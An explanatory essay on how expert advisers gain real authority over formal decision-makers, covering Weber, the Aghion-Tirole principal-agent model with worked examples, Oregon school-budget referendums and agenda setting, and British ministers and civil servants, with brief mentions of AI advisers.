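# How expert advisers gain power over the people who formally decide, from civil servants to AI

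## Formal authority and real authority

Political theorists and economists have long studied how experts gain power over the people they advise. A government, a company or a court gives someone the right to decide and employs others to work out what the decision should be. These advisers usually know more about the matter than the person deciding, and the more technical it is, the less power the right to decide may give that person without their help.

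A minister may have only twenty minutes before a meeting to read a ninety-page paper on drinking-water limits. Her officials recommend the middle one of three limits. She can't test the toxicology and has no time to go through the costings, so she signs. The decision is legally hers, but she would have signed just as readily if the officials had recommended the strictest limit, so in practice they made the choice.

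In economics, the minister is the principal, who has the right to decide, and her officials are agents, who carry out tasks on her behalf. An agent can also be an office or an AI system. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) call the right to decide formal authority and effective control over the decision real authority. The minister kept formal authority, but her officials had real authority. Approving a proposal without the knowledge needed to judge it is called rubber-stamping, and it can happen at every level of an organisation. In Aghion and Tirole's example, a company's shareholders barely control the board, the board may answer in practice to the top executives, and the executives often rubber-stamp what the divisions send up.

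*Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2025) lists the standard assumptions of principal-agent theory. The two that matter most here are that the principal can't directly see what the agent does and that the agent may want something different from what the principal wants. If either didn't hold, the problem would mostly go away. A minister would catch a bad recommendation if she could follow every step of the analysis, and she would have little reason to check if her officials wanted exactly what she wants.

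Officials have three main ways of getting real authority over a minister. They can choose which options she sees, which is called agenda control. If a briefing paper gives her three options, someone may have left out a fourth. They can also control the information she receives, to the point where she has no other source for it. Or they can write the draft, since a minister with an hour to spare will change a few clauses and leave the other two hundred as they are. An adviser doesn't have to be human to do these things. *Behavioural feasible set* (Park, 2026) makes the same point about AI systems that propose the options and frame the trade-offs while managers keep the power to approve.

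### Weber on knowledge and secrecy

The classic statement of the problem comes from the German sociologist Max Weber, in *Bureaucracy* (English translation 1968). He wrote that the political master always faces the trained official as "a dilettante facing the expert". He thought this held under any form of government, whether the master was a people armed with referendums, a parliament that could bring down ministers, an elected president or a hereditary king. An absolute king is if anything the worst placed, because officials are his only source of information, whereas a constitutional king also hears other people criticise them in public. Weber's example is Frederick the Great of Prussia, whose angry decrees abolishing serfdom came to nothing because officials ignored them as an amateur's passing ideas. The example is slightly odd because, as Weber tells it, the officials failed to carry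 out Frederick's orders rather than misleading him about serfdom. That is closer to what political scientists now call bureaucratic drift.

Secrecy adds to the advantage officials get from knowledge. Weber granted that some secrecy is useful, as in diplomacy and military planning. But he thought officials carry it far beyond those fields because it protects their power, and that they defend few things as fanatically as the "office secret". In his account, when a parliament tries to get expert knowledge by its own means, for instance by using a right of investigation to question the people affected, officials resist because a badly informed parliament is weak, which suits them. Weber mostly asserts these claims rather than documenting them.

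Weber also described limits to officials' power. He argued that being indispensable doesn't make officials powerful, because slave economies depended on slaves, who had no power. Private firms know their own trade better than the officials who regulate them, since a firm loses money when it miscalculates, while an official who publishes a wrong statistic usually faces no consequences. A monarch can replace uncooperative officials as long as others are waiting for promotion. Rulers also learned to use experts to check one another, through standing councils where the responsible experts submitted written opinions and other members gave reasoned votes. Those councils lost influence once governments wanted quick, unified decisions. Weber called the normal power of a developed bureaucracy "overtowering" but left open whether it was growing in the modern states of his day.

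### The model

Aghion and Tirole, who present their approach as following Weber, built a model in which one can work out how much real authority an official gets from knowing a given amount more than the minister. Weber gives no way to do this.

A principal can carry out one of at least three projects, or none. At the start the projects all look alike to everybody, and at least one is bad enough that nobody would want to choose at random. The best project for the principal is worth B to her. The best project for the agent gives him a private benefit b, which could be easier work, useful experience or a better career.

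Both then try to find out what the projects are worth. She succeeds with probability E and otherwise learns nothing. He succeeds with probability e. Either can raise their odds by working harder, but every further increase takes more effort than the last.

The remaining parameter is congruence, α (alpha), which measures how far the agent's preferred choice also serves the principal. If his favourite project goes ahead, she gets αB on average. In the simplest case, only two projects matter, one worth B to her and the other worth nothing, and α is the chance that she and the agent favour the same one.

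Now go through the cases. If she is informed, she picks her own favourite, whatever he recommends, and gets B. If she is uninformed and he is informed, he recommends his favourite. She could reject it, but then she gets nothing, and if she picked some other project herself she might hit one of the terrible ones. Since αB is better than nothing, she signs. If neither of them has learned anything, no project goes ahead. Her expected payoff is therefore

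EB + (1 − E)eαB − g(E),

where g(E) is her cost of learning. The agent settles the outcome with probability (1 − E)e.

Suppose B is 100, α is 0.6 and e is 0.8, and compare a minister who nearly always understands her papers (E = 0.9) with one who rarely does (E = 0.1). In the last row of the table, the minister is still ill-informed but her official is better informed.

| E | e | She decides | The agent decides | Nothing happens | Her payoff before costs |
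|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 90% | 8% | 2% | 94.8 |
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 10% | 72% | 18% | 53.2 |
| 0.1 | 0.99 | 10% | 89% | 1% | 63.5 |

The two ministers have the same formal authority, but the official decides nine times as often under the ill-informed minister, who gets a little over half of what the other minister gets.

### Why principals check good advisers less

The ill-informed minister may be right not to read the papers, though she may also be lazy. If she raises E slightly, she gains B in the extra cases where she is informed, but gives up the average of eαB she would have got in those cases by signing. Her net gain per unit of E is therefore B(1 − eα). A sensible principal keeps studying until that gain only just justifies the effort of learning a little more.

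Because e and α both enter with a minus sign, she gains less from checking the agent when he is better informed and when his aims are closer to hers. With the numbers above, the gain is 52. If e rises to 0.99, the gain falls to about 41, and if α also rises to 0.9, it falls to about 11.

Suppose learning costs her 50E², a figure chosen to make the arithmetic easy. Her best choice of E is then 1 − eα. With the original official, she becomes informed 52% of the time and he decides in 38% of cases. With the official who has e = 0.99 and α = 0.9, she becomes informed 11% of the time and he decides in 88% of cases. Her lower effort is reasonable, because she has little to gain from checking the better official.

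*When Thinking Pays Off* reaches a similar result for people who take advice from AI.

In that 2025 paper's model, a person either accepts the system's answer or works the problem out alone, which takes effort. A rational person will sometimes accept the answer even though she would have been more likely than the system to get it right, because the gain in accuracy isn't worth the effort. The paper proposes a bonus for deciding independently as a remedy.

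### Losing control, and giving it away

Anything that makes learning harder for the principal increases the agent's real authority, just as greater ability in the agent does. Aghion and Tirole discuss several such causes, of which overload is the most familiar. A minister responsible for thirty subjects can give more attention to one only by giving less to the others, so it is harder for her to raise E and she signs more papers unread. Urgency is another cause. If a decision loses value with every week of delay, she stops investigating sooner, and if she trusts the agent enough, she doesn't investigate at all.

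Several superiors can supervise an agent less than one would. If they all benefit from a good decision, each may leave the checking to the others. If they want different things, the agent could lose authority because one of them may veto his proposal, or gain it by playing them off against each other. Good incentives also shift real authority to the agent. When his pay depends on results, he works harder, and his superior has less reason to check his work.

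In Aghion and Tirole's model, an official has a motive for the secrecy Weber described even if he has no special love of power. Suppose he can give the minister background material that would make her own study easier. If she then learns enough to choose for herself, he gets only a share, β, of his private benefit b. If she doesn't, he gets all of b whenever he is informed, which happens with probability e. So he gains from helping her only if β is greater than e, and the more often he is informed, the less he gains. An official who is informed 80% of the time will keep the material to himself unless her own choice would give him more than 80% of what he wants.

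All of this makes lost control look like a failure, and often it isn't. The agent also chooses how hard to work, and his return on a little more effort is (1 − E)b. When the minister is informed 90% of the time, he keeps only a tenth of the benefit of finding a good project, because she will usually overrule him. When she is informed 10% of the time he keeps nine tenths. Close supervision kills initiative. This is different from the policing of tax cheats or embezzlers, where everyone knows beforehand what the wrong action is and more checking simply produces better behaviour. Aghion and Tirole go as far as to conclude that a well-run firm always gives its managers somewhat too many subordinates, since an overloaded boss can credibly promise not to interfere. (A boss who merely promised to go and play golf would not be believable.)

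A principal can go further and hand over the formal right itself. That right matters only when both sides are informed and disagree, so with everyone's effort held fixed it is worth Ee(1 − α)B to her. For the ill-informed minister in the example, that is 3.2 out of a total of 53.2. If the official, now safe from her veto, raised e from 0.8 to 0.9, she would get 54 from his choices alone and could stop reading the papers. Delegation makes most sense when the decision matters little to the principal or a lot to the agent, when she trusts him, or when the matter is so new that she has no experience to draw on. The case for it is weak when she already knows the subject well, because his initiative then adds little.

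People don't behave quite like this. In *The Lure of Authority*, Fehr, Herz and Wilkening (2013) had subjects play a version of the model for money. Principals delegated in only about 40% of the cases where doing so would have raised their expected income, though they predicted fairly accurately how hard the agents would work. Principals who had delegated and then seen the agent ignore what they knew were less likely to delegate in the next round. Whoever held the right to decide put in more effort than was profitable, while between 30% and 50% of subordinates put in none. The model's predictions about which way behaviour would shift still held up well.

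The extra effort is somewhat reassuring, since it suggests that people with formal authority check more than someone who only wanted to maximise their income would. But subjects in the laboratory chose their effort by picking a number and paying for it, whereas a minister who wants to check more has to find the time.

### Losing power and being worse off

The example shows that an official can decide more often without making the minister worse off. Between the first and second rows of the table, the official decides more often and the minister is worse off. Between the second and third, his share of the decisions rises from 72% to 89%, but she gains about 10 because he now finds a tolerable project in cases where nothing would have happened. The contrast is sharper when the cost of learning is included. The minister who gets the excellent official cuts her own share of the decisions from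 52% to 11%, and her payoff after costs rises from 61.5 to 89.7.

That result depends on the minister knowing α, as she does in the model. A real minister has to guess how far her officials' aims match hers, and the guess matters most when the officials are very well informed. Suppose e is 0.99 and she believes α is 0.9 when it is really 0.3. She barely checks, expects a payoff of about 90 and gets about 37. If she had known the true α, she would have become informed 70% of the time and received about 54. She may take a long time to discover her mistake, because she rarely learns enough to compare the official's choice with her own.

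People may also value power for its own sake. Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2013), in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, tested this by finding the point at which each principal was indifferent between keeping a decision and delegating it. Each option amounted to a lottery over sums of money. The same people later valued the two lotteries with no mention of who had been in control. On average, they valued the delegation lottery 16.7% more highly. Since they had earlier been indifferent between the two options, they had been giving up that difference to make the decision themselves. The difference was larger when the stakes were higher.

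Citizens seem to notice the difference too. In a survey experiment in Britain, Wuttke and colleagues described AI systems used in tax administration, welfare benefits and bail decisions. Descriptions that stressed efficiency raised trust in government but lowered people's sense of control. When the descriptions stressed that officials could not assess the system, do without it or challenge it, both trust and the sense of control dropped sharply. The experiment measured attitudes towards short written scenarios, so it does not show who actually has control.

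A principal who knows nothing can still refuse the agent's proposal. In the basic model this doesn't help her, because every proposal the agent would make leaves her at least as well off as no project. Aghion and Tirole point out in a footnote that refusal can help if the payoffs are different. If one of the serious candidate projects would do her real harm, and the agent can prove which one it is, she can refuse to sign anything until he shows her that his proposal is a different one. A minister who can't judge the toxicology can still demand the test results that rule out the most dangerous limit. The threat to refuse works only as long as she can live with having no decision at all. If the reversion (what happens if she rejects the proposal) is bad enough, she will sign almost anything, and an agent who can make a single take-it-or-leave-it proposal has every reason to use that.

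## Oregon school budgets: one proposal, accept or reject

For decades, school officials in Oregon wrote a budget each year, and if it needed more local tax than the law let them raise on their own, the district's voters had to approve it in a referendum. Voters could only accept or reject the proposed budget. If they rejected it, the district got the reversion, an amount that the state constitution fixed in advance.

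Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, give a slightly simplified formula for the reversion, which was a base tied to the district's 1916 spending and compounded at 6% a year. By 1971 that multiplied the base by about 25, so a district with a base of $20,000 could raise roughly $490,000 without a vote. A district with a base of zero could raise nothing without one. Education Week (1989) reported that in May 1989, 100 of Oregon's 303 districts still had no tax base and had to ask their voters for money every year. In several cases voters had refused and the schools had shut.

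### The setter model

Romer and Rosenthal call whoever writes the proposal the setter. They assume the setter wants the largest budget that will pass. The setter needn't be greedy to want this, since a school superintendent may sincerely believe that more schooling is good for the town.

Half of the other voters want a bigger budget than the median voter does, and half want a smaller one. Suppose she wants a budget of 100 and minds overspending as much as underspending, so that 130 is as bad for her as 70. If the reversion is 40, rejecting the proposal leaves her 60 short, so she will accept a budget as high as 160, which is 60 too much. For any reversion q below 100, the setter can get 200 − q. If the other voters judge budgets the same way, everyone who wants a bigger budget than she does will also vote yes, giving the proposal a majority.

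| Reversion | Budget the setter gets | Distance from what the median voter wants |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 100 |
| 40 | 160 | 60 |
| 90 | 110 | 10 |
| 120 | 120 (the reversion stands) | 20 |

In the first three rows, the median voter ends up just as well off as if she had voted no, and the setter takes all the gains from agreement. In the last row, a majority wants to spend less than the reversion, but only the setter can propose a cut, and he has no reason to.

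Unlike the minister in the earlier example, who signed because she couldn't judge the paper, this voter knows exactly what she wants and what each budget would bring. The setter still gets a budget twice the size she wants when the reversion is zero. His power comes entirely from being the only one who may make a proposal.

Voters can therefore be better off with less formal authority. If officials can raise 90 without voter approval, the budget ends up at 110. If they need approval for every dollar, it ends up at 200, because rejecting the tax would close the schools. Romer and Rosenthal applied the same reasoning to bills then before Congress that would have required federal programmes to justify their budgets from zero every five years. Most critics worried about the workload. Romer and Rosenthal added that a reversion of zero may benefit an agency if Congress can't bear to close it and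 is too busy to write a budget for it.

Their other example is a highway department that wants to replace an old bridge. The worse the old bridge is, the more expensive a new one the department can get past the voters, although standard cost-benefit analysis would recommend the same new bridge in either case. With a bad enough old bridge, every single voter would have preferred a cheaper replacement than the one they approve. (The example also shows that with less tidy preferences the voter whose consent matters needn't be the median one.)

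### The votes of 1971

If the setter model is right, districts with lower reversions should spend more, whereas the reversion should have little effect on what passes if anyone could put a rival budget on the ballot. Oregon was a good place to test this because reversions varied widely between districts and depended on decisions made half a century earlier.

Ladha, Romer and Rosenthal (1982), in *If at First You Don't Succeed*, studied 111 districts that voted on their budgets in 1971. Officials could try again after a defeat, up to six times that year. Sixty-nine districts passed a budget at the first vote, 25 at the second, 13 at the third and 4 at the fourth. It was very rare for a district to fail altogether, though some did and had to close their schools for months. The model also predicts that failure will be rare, since a setter who knows his voters asks for an amount they will only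 just accept.

The average first proposal was $957 per student. Rejection would have left the average district with about $487, including $258 in local money and $229 in state aid. Ladha and colleagues looked for a threshold below which voters would think the schools couldn't open, and estimated it at $211 per student. Districts just below it proposed budgets 14.3% higher than districts just above it. The 14.3% figure is rough, and the data are compatible with anything from about 4% to 25%. Still, the result fits the idea that officials can ask for more when the alternative is closed schools.

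Above the threshold, the simple model predicts that proposals should keep falling as the reversion rises, as they do in the table. In the estimates, they rose by a little under 2% for every 10% increase in the reversion. *Bureaucrats Versus Voters* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1979) had extended the model to officials who don't know who will turn out to vote, and in that version a higher reversion can raise or lower proposals. The extended model is therefore consistent with the estimates, but it is harder to test. Most of the support for the setter model in these data comes from the threat of closure.

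Voters' ignorance of state aid made the setter's threat stronger. Ladha and colleagues estimated that voters failed to take about 97% of the aid into account, so they behaved almost as if it didn't exist. This helped the setter in two ways. With the earlier numbers, suppose the true reversion is 40, of which 30 is state aid. Informed voters accept a total of 160. Voters who don't know about the aid think rejection would leave only 10, so they accept a local budget of 190. They also don't count the state's 30 toward that budget, so the schools get 220.

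In the Oregon data, this ignorance had two effects. Each dollar of aid added a full dollar to spending and took nothing off local taxes, which raised proposed budgets by roughly 30%. Many voters also wrongly thought their district was below the closure threshold. The average aid payment alone was more than $211, so nearly every district would have been above the threshold if voters had counted the aid.

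Ladha and colleagues inferred voters' ignorance from the pattern of spending, without asking voters what they knew. *Political Markets, Property Tax Referenda, and Local School Spending*, which covers Oregon districts that held referendums between 1981 and 1986, found a different pattern. In large districts, state aid replaced local property tax almost dollar for dollar, but the districts still used the implied threat of closure to get more money than voters wanted to spend. So the evidence for the threat is stronger than the evidence for ignorance.

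### Asking again

Romer and Rosenthal's extended model predicts that officials who lose a budget vote will propose a smaller budget next, even if they learn nothing from the defeat. Officials who are unsure about turnout should start with a high budget, hoping for favorable turnout, and lower it step by step if it fails. Those who do learn from a defeat should cut more after a heavy loss than after a narrow one.

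Ladha and colleagues found little sign of either. Of the 42 budgets that lost the first vote, officials resubmitted 16 unchanged and slightly raised 3. They cut the other 23, but only 10 of them by more than 2%. The average proposal fell from $985 per student to $973. Yet the researchers estimated that asking for $50 per student too much in an average district cut the yes vote from 53.5% to 44.6%.

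A sample of only 42 defeats could be too small to reveal a modest amount of learning. The officials may also have understood their voters quite well. Ladha and colleagues cite a Michigan district where a budget lost and then passed unchanged, mainly because more women with school-age children turned out the second time. In some Oregon districts, no votes fell between the first and second votes even though turnout rose a lot, which hints that some people changed sides as closure came nearer. If so, officials had little reason to cut their budgets. Voters have less power to refuse a budget when officials can propose it again with less time left before the schools have to shut.

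### The safety net

Districts with a low reversion may differ from their neighbours in other ways that affect spending, so a change in the rule itself is a better test than a comparison between districts. Oregon changed its rule in May 1987, when voters approved a measure that Oregonians called the safety net, by 56% to 44% according to Ballotpedia's *Oregon 1987 ballot measures*. It allowed districts to levy property tax up to the last amount voters had approved, so losing a vote no longer meant closing the schools.

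In *The twilight of the setter* (2017), Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal used this change to test the model again. Before 1987 the reversion was often zero or very low. From 1987 to 1990 it was at least the previous year's spending, not adjusted for inflation. They found that the safety net sharply limited officials' ability to win approval for relatively large budgets by threatening voters with the reversion. This is probably the most persuasive evidence for the setter model, because the districts and the officials stayed much the same while the reversion changed.

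The model also implies that the safety net would do little to reverse past overspending. If last year's budget was 160 and the median voter wants 100, a reversion of 160 stops officials from asking for more, but voters still can't get less, as in the last row of the table. Only inflation would gradually reduce the budget's real value. A reversion close to what voters want would serve them much better than last year's budget, though someone would have to work out what they want.

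The experiment didn't last. In 1989 voters rejected a plan for permanent new tax bases by 59% to 41%, as Ballotpedia's *Oregon Ballot Measure 1 (May 1989)* records. In November 1990 they approved Measure 5, which, according to Willamette Week's *Nov. 6, 1990* (2022), "effectively ended local control of school finance".

### Choosing the order of votes

An Oregon ballot concerned a single number, the size of the school budget. Many decisions involve several questions, such as how much to spend on schools and how much on roads, and a group may vote several times before it decides. Someone who controls the order of those votes can have much more power over the result than the Oregon officials had.

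Ali, Bernheim and colleagues (2023), in *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature*, give a small example. Three voters rank four policies as follows.

| | First | Second | Third | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | Z | W | X | Y |
| Voter 2 | X | Y | Z | W |
| Voter 3 | Y | Z | W | X |

The current policy is Z. The setter likes W best, then X, then Y, then Z. She first proposes Y, which voters 2 and 3 prefer to Z, so it passes. Then she proposes X, which voters 1 and 2 prefer to Y. Finally she proposes W, which voters 1 and 3 prefer to X. A majority approved every step, and the setter now has her favourite policy, but all three voters prefer the original policy, Z, to W.

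McKelvey (1976), in *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control*, proved that this is not unusual. *Limits on Agenda Control in Spatial Voting Games* (Feld, Grofman and Miller, 1989) sets out the theorem and its conditions. When policies vary on two or more dimensions, there is almost never one that beats or ties every other in a majority vote. Without such a policy, a chain of majority votes can lead from any policy to any other, however extreme. A setter who knows everyone's preferences can therefore reach any outcome she wants, as long as people vote at each step for the option they prefer.

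That last condition matters a great deal, and so does when the current policy is voted on. Parliaments in the British and American tradition normally vote on it last. Any proposal that has survived until then must beat the current policy, so the setter can do no better than make a single take-it-or-leave-it offer, as in Oregon. In the example, she would get Y, her third choice, because only Y beats Z. Feld and colleagues also show that leading a group away from the centre of its members' opinions usually takes an impractically long series of votes, or proposals that swing wildly from one side to the other.

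Looking ahead gives voters only limited protection. If the setter has to announce her whole agenda beforehand, voters who look ahead can hold her to X in the example. But Ali and colleagues show that if she can choose each proposal after seeing the previous vote, and has three rounds, she gets W again. Voters 1 and 3 can see that accepting Y leads to W, but they accept it because rejecting it would still leave her two rounds, which is enough to get X, and both prefer W to X. To stop her, they would have to commit to voting no every time, and they have no way to do that.

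This holds whenever, for every policy except the setter's favourite, there is another policy that both she and a majority prefer to it. In the standard models, that is almost always true when policy has three or more dimensions, and a setter can make it true by adding payments to particular voters. She also needs a deadline, because she is much weaker in earlier models where the group can reopen the question for ever.

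All this is theory, and it makes the strong assumption that the setter knows what everyone wants. Plott and Levine (1978), in *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions*, started from a real case. Both belonged to a large flying club that was about to choose a new fleet of aircraft. Earlier discussions had cut hundreds of thousands of possible fleets to a few hundred, and members disagreed strongly about those. The club would decide by majority vote at a single meeting. Plott and Levine had their own preferences and a chance to shape the agenda, so they designed it to steer the club's choice. They concluded that in some circumstances one can control a group's decision through the agenda alone, though they didn't yet know how wide the range of circumstances was.

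### Amendments and rivals

The Oregon officials would have lost most of their power if voters could have amended the budget. Against a proposal of 160, anyone could have moved 140, then somebody else 120, and each amendment would have won until the budget reached 100. With several dimensions open amendment is less reliable, because there may be no resting point for it to reach. It does at least take the choice of the next proposal away from one person. (Writing the first draft is a milder form of the setter's power, and it can survive a right to amend.)

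A rival proposer has a similar effect, even if voters can still only accept or reject what is on the ballot. If a taxpayers' group could have put its own budget next to the officials' 160, any amount between 40 and 160 would have won. In the early 1980s, Oregon briefly let officials put two budgets to the vote at once. Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal (2014), in *Some Simple Tests of Rational Voting and Agenda Setting*, derive a related prediction that officials with this option should still offer only one.

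Romer and Rosenthal point out that people who want smaller budgets have the most to gain from breaking the setter's monopoly, but that organising them may be very expensive. Some places let citizens put proposals on the ballot, and earlier researchers expected this to pull policy towards the median voter. A later paper, *Political resource allocation*, presents a model in which the effect depends on how far representatives' aims differ from the voters' and on how uncertain everyone is about what voters want. A rival budget must also be one a school could run on, and the people best able to write it usually work for the superintendent.

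## British ministers and their civil servants

A British minister is in a stronger position than an Oregon voter was, because she can send a proposal back, ask for another option or write her own. But officials who stay when governments change do almost all the drafting. Ministers from both main parties have complained that by the time a question reaches them, there is little left to decide. Researchers who interviewed the officials found that they had a lot of freedom but spent much of their time trying to work out what the minister wanted.

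### From the policy team to the red box

Suppose a minister wants to simplify the government's many schemes for small businesses. She tells her officials, who work up options and some weeks later send her a submission, the standard written request for a decision. *Making decisions in government*, a guide for new ministers from the Institute for Government, a London think tank, lists the usual contents: why she has to decide, several options with their risks and benefits, and a recommendation. The evidence usually goes in an annex.

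The official drafting the advice may be quite junior. In *How Policy is Really Made*, Page (2006) mentions one who had to advise a minister on this question in their first policy job, two years after leaving university.

The drafters also decide which options to leave out. The Institute for Government's *Handling submissions as a special adviser* records a warning from George Eustice, a former environment secretary, about submissions with three options, of which two make no sense and the third is the one officials want. Most of the officials who spoke to Page themselves raised the possibility that the alternatives they offered ministers were "straw men". A minister who gets such a paper is close to the position of the Oregon voters, with a choice between one real proposal and carrying on as before. She can ask for a fourth option, but that means more weeks of work and perhaps a late decision.

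The submission then goes to her private office, the small team of civil servants who run her diary and choose what goes into the red box of papers she takes away to read. One former special adviser (a political appointee who works for a minister) told the Institute for Government about receiving 30 to 50 submissions a day. Reading forty at five minutes each would take more than three hours. This is the overload in Aghion and Tirole's model. The private office therefore sorts the submissions by urgency, and the minister may hand some to junior ministers or officials.

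Civil servants often also write the summaries that ministers read. David Davis, who ran the department for leaving the European Union from 2016 to 2018, complained of receiving a document of five or ten pages with a two-page summary on top, then a one-page summary, then a handwritten note from his private secretary. He called this "information control". It may have been, but a busy minister has good reason to want the one-page version, and the Institute for Government advises ministers to set a maximum length for submissions.

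Many decisions need the agreement of other departments. The small-business minister will need at least the Treasury's. She can take her proposal to the cabinet or to one of its committees, whose decisions bind the whole government. She can also use a write-round, in which she writes to every member of the relevant committee to ask for their agreement. If a colleague objects, the officials in the cabinet secretariat help to broker a deal or call a meeting.

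Officials from the departments concerned have often met before the ministers do. Richard Crossman, a Labour cabinet minister in the 1960s, wrote in his diaries that he took some time to notice the network of officials' committees running alongside the ministerial ones. The officials had often "pre-cooked" the business so thoroughly that ministers found it very hard to reach a different conclusion from theirs.

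### Crossman, Benn and *Yes Minister*

Crossman's *The Diaries of a Cabinet Minister* is still the best-known account of a minister losing control to his department. It began to appear in 1975, the year after he died, and the government went to court to stop its publication. Crossman became housing minister in October 1964 and within days was comparing his office to a padded cell. His private secretary explained that he could move his papers from the in-tray to the out-tray without marking them, and officials would handle them and he would never see them again.

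In that first week Crossman also accepted a plan by the prime minister, Harold Wilson, to give control of land-use planning to a new ministry, seeing no great harm in it. His permanent secretary (the department's top official), Dame Evelyn Sharp, thought the housing ministry couldn't do its job without planning, and she fought and won a campaign across Whitehall to keep it. Crossman wrote that she was saving the department from his "stupidity and ignorance".

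An official had reversed something that both her minister and the prime minister had accepted, which shows great authority. But by Crossman's account she was right, and his ministry ended up stronger. She was also protecting her department's territory, and we can't tell from the episode which motive mattered more to her.

Tony Benn, who became industry secretary in March 1974, later made the harsher accusation that the civil service offers ministers a deal: do what officials want, and they will help you pretend in public that you are carrying out your manifesto. Labour had just fought an election promising a National Enterprise Board to buy into private companies, and planning agreements between the government and large firms. Benn recorded that his permanent secretary, Sir Antony Part, asked him early on whether he really meant to go ahead with all this, which he did. The government's policy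 paper that August was much weaker than Benn wanted and made the planning agreements voluntary. In June 1975 Wilson moved him to the energy department.

It's hard to know how much of this was the officials' doing, and it's quite possible that Benn's own colleagues defeated him. Wilson disliked the plans himself and took personal charge of the policy paper. Part had more than one superior, and his question could have been obstruction or a fairly good guess about where the prime minister stood.

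Antony Jay and Jonathan Lynn drew heavily on this kind of testimony for their BBC comedy *Yes Minister*, which began in 1980. They took the title from Crossman's diary, along with the basic situation of a new minister surrounded by polite people who know far more than he does. The diary's advice about the trays is given almost unchanged to the fictional minister, Jim Hacker. The writers also had private informants, including people who had worked for Wilson in Downing Street. Politicians and their aides supplied much of the material, so politicians' frequent praise for the series' accuracy adds little to what Crossman and Benn had already said.

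The complaint persists. *Getting a Grip on the System*, a 2024 report by the think tank Policy Exchange, concluded that ministers' ability to influence the system had declined dramatically. It was based on interviews with former cabinet ministers, special advisers and two former cabinet secretaries. Their accounts are useful testimony about what holding office feels like, but a minister who achieved little has an obvious reason to blame the department.

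### Two years in the job

Ministers rarely stay long enough to learn their subject. Secretaries of state, who head departments, have spent a little over two years in each post on average, according to *The IfG Ministers Database tells us a lot about the last six decades in UK politics*, an Institute for Government article on the Smart Thinking website. For those who started after the 2016 Brexit referendum, the average was one year and three months. The article adds that since 1997 Britain has had 23 chief secretaries to the Treasury and 25 junior housing ministers.

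Ministerial turnover has remained high over the last two years. The Institute for Government's *Whitehall Monitor 2026* (2026) describes how Keir Starmer planned a small reshuffle in September 2025 but, after losing his deputy over unpaid tax, moved or removed more than half of all ministers. Of the 27 who attended cabinet, 13 changed jobs or left. In 2026 Andy Burnham replaced Starmer as prime minister.

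By Weber's reasoning, this should give officials power, because the minister remains a dilettante. But British officials also change posts often. The middle-ranking officials in Page's research had been in their posts for an average of 17 months when he and a colleague interviewed them, and only 31% had done similar work before. British officials who dealt with other EU countries noticed that their counterparts stayed longer. One recalled an early meeting where everyone was in tears because somebody was leaving after 25 years, and said the European Commission always complained about how often the British changed.

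A minister's officials are often nearly as new to the subject as she is. Their advantage is mainly that they have more time and there are more of them. A team can spend two months on a paper that the minister reads in five minutes. *When trust is lost* (Keenan and Thomas, 2026) reports around 35,000 policy officials in central government and some 250 ministers and special advisers, a ratio of about 140 to one.

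### Officials who guess what ministers want

Most of the testimony against officials concerns permanent secretaries. In *Policy bureaucracy*, Page and Jenkins (2005) studied officials several grades lower, who write most of the policy. Their findings, from interviews with 140 civil servants, are the main evidence against the *Yes Minister* view.

These officials had a lot of freedom, mostly because ministers gave them so little direction. A team redesigning the government grant to local authorities knew only that ministers wanted the system to be "fairer" and "more easily understandable", apart from a point about fire services. Page notes that those two aims nearly contradict each other. Another official, who had to write a white paper (a formal statement of government policy) on a major public service, was told to work out for himself what it should cover. In a third case, a manager asked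 two officials who had never worked on policy to write a set of regulations. One of them had an uncle in Parliament, who sent them material on how regulations pass.

The details civil servants settled were often the ones that mattered. A law against dangerous dogs can be powerful or nearly useless depending on how it defines a dangerous dog. A law for seizing drug dealers' assets may have a huge loophole if its drafters treat the family home wrongly.

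The officials Page and Jenkins met used much of this freedom to try to work out what their ministers wanted, whereas on Benn's account they would have used it to pursue their own policies. They looked for clues in ministers' speeches, newspapers, white papers and the government's replies to parliamentary committees, and they asked colleagues and interest groups. Once they had a clear choice to present, they could ask the minister for a "steer", an indication of what she wanted that neither side treated as quite binding. Many complained that they couldn't get the minister interested at all.

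*Bureaucracies and Policy Ideas* (Bach, 2021), a review of the research, uses the term "shadow of hierarchy" for what constrains officials. The minister may not see a draft until it is finished, but officials know she will have to approve it, so they keep asking themselves what she would accept. In the terms of Aghion and Tirole's model, this raises congruence. The official still makes the choice, but he tries to make the one the minister would have made.

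British officials have to guess what ministers want partly because of how Britain organises its ministries. In Sweden, Page found, a politically appointed state secretary in each ministry met even fairly junior officials every week, so those officials didn't have to guess what the politicians wanted. The British officials were also describing their own conduct, and they have as much reason to claim loyalty as a disappointed minister has to accuse them of disloyalty.

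### What agreement conceals

When officials anticipate what a minister wants, it is very difficult to find out who has influence. Suppose the ministers in two departments each want to spend £70 million on a scheme, while their officials would prefer to spend £30 million. In the first department, officials work out what the minister wants and recommend £70 million, and she signs. In the second, officials recommend £30 million, and the minister signs because she has no time to question it. A researcher who counts how often ministers reject advice will find no rejections in either department, although one minister got all the money she wanted and the other got less than half.

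Ministers can anticipate officials' reactions too. If the second minister expects months of resistance, she may ask for only £30 million from the start, and the file will then look as if officials obeyed her instruction. The political scientist Carl Friedrich described this problem in the 1930s and called it the rule of anticipated reactions.

To tell these cases apart, a researcher has to know what ministers and officials each wanted before they started adjusting to each other. Often the minister had no specific preference. A minister who asks for a "fairer" grant, for example, has no view on most of the formula, so nobody yields when officials write it. In other cases the minister's view came from officials. Page credits some of the civil servants behind the Proceeds of Crime Act 2002, who had worked in the field for a while, with starting the policy. Labour put their ideas in its 2001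 manifesto, so officials who then carried out the manifesto were obeying their ministers and also getting their own policy.

Sometimes it is unclear whether the minister agreed at all. Officials at the Scottish Office appear to have believed, or suggested, that their minister had approved the project for a Scottish Parliament. Nobody could find a record of his approval, and by then he had died.

Bach also points out that scholars tend to pick cases in which officials' ideas won, and those cases can't show when officials fail. Comparisons between countries work better, such as one he discusses of tax policy in New Zealand and Ireland.

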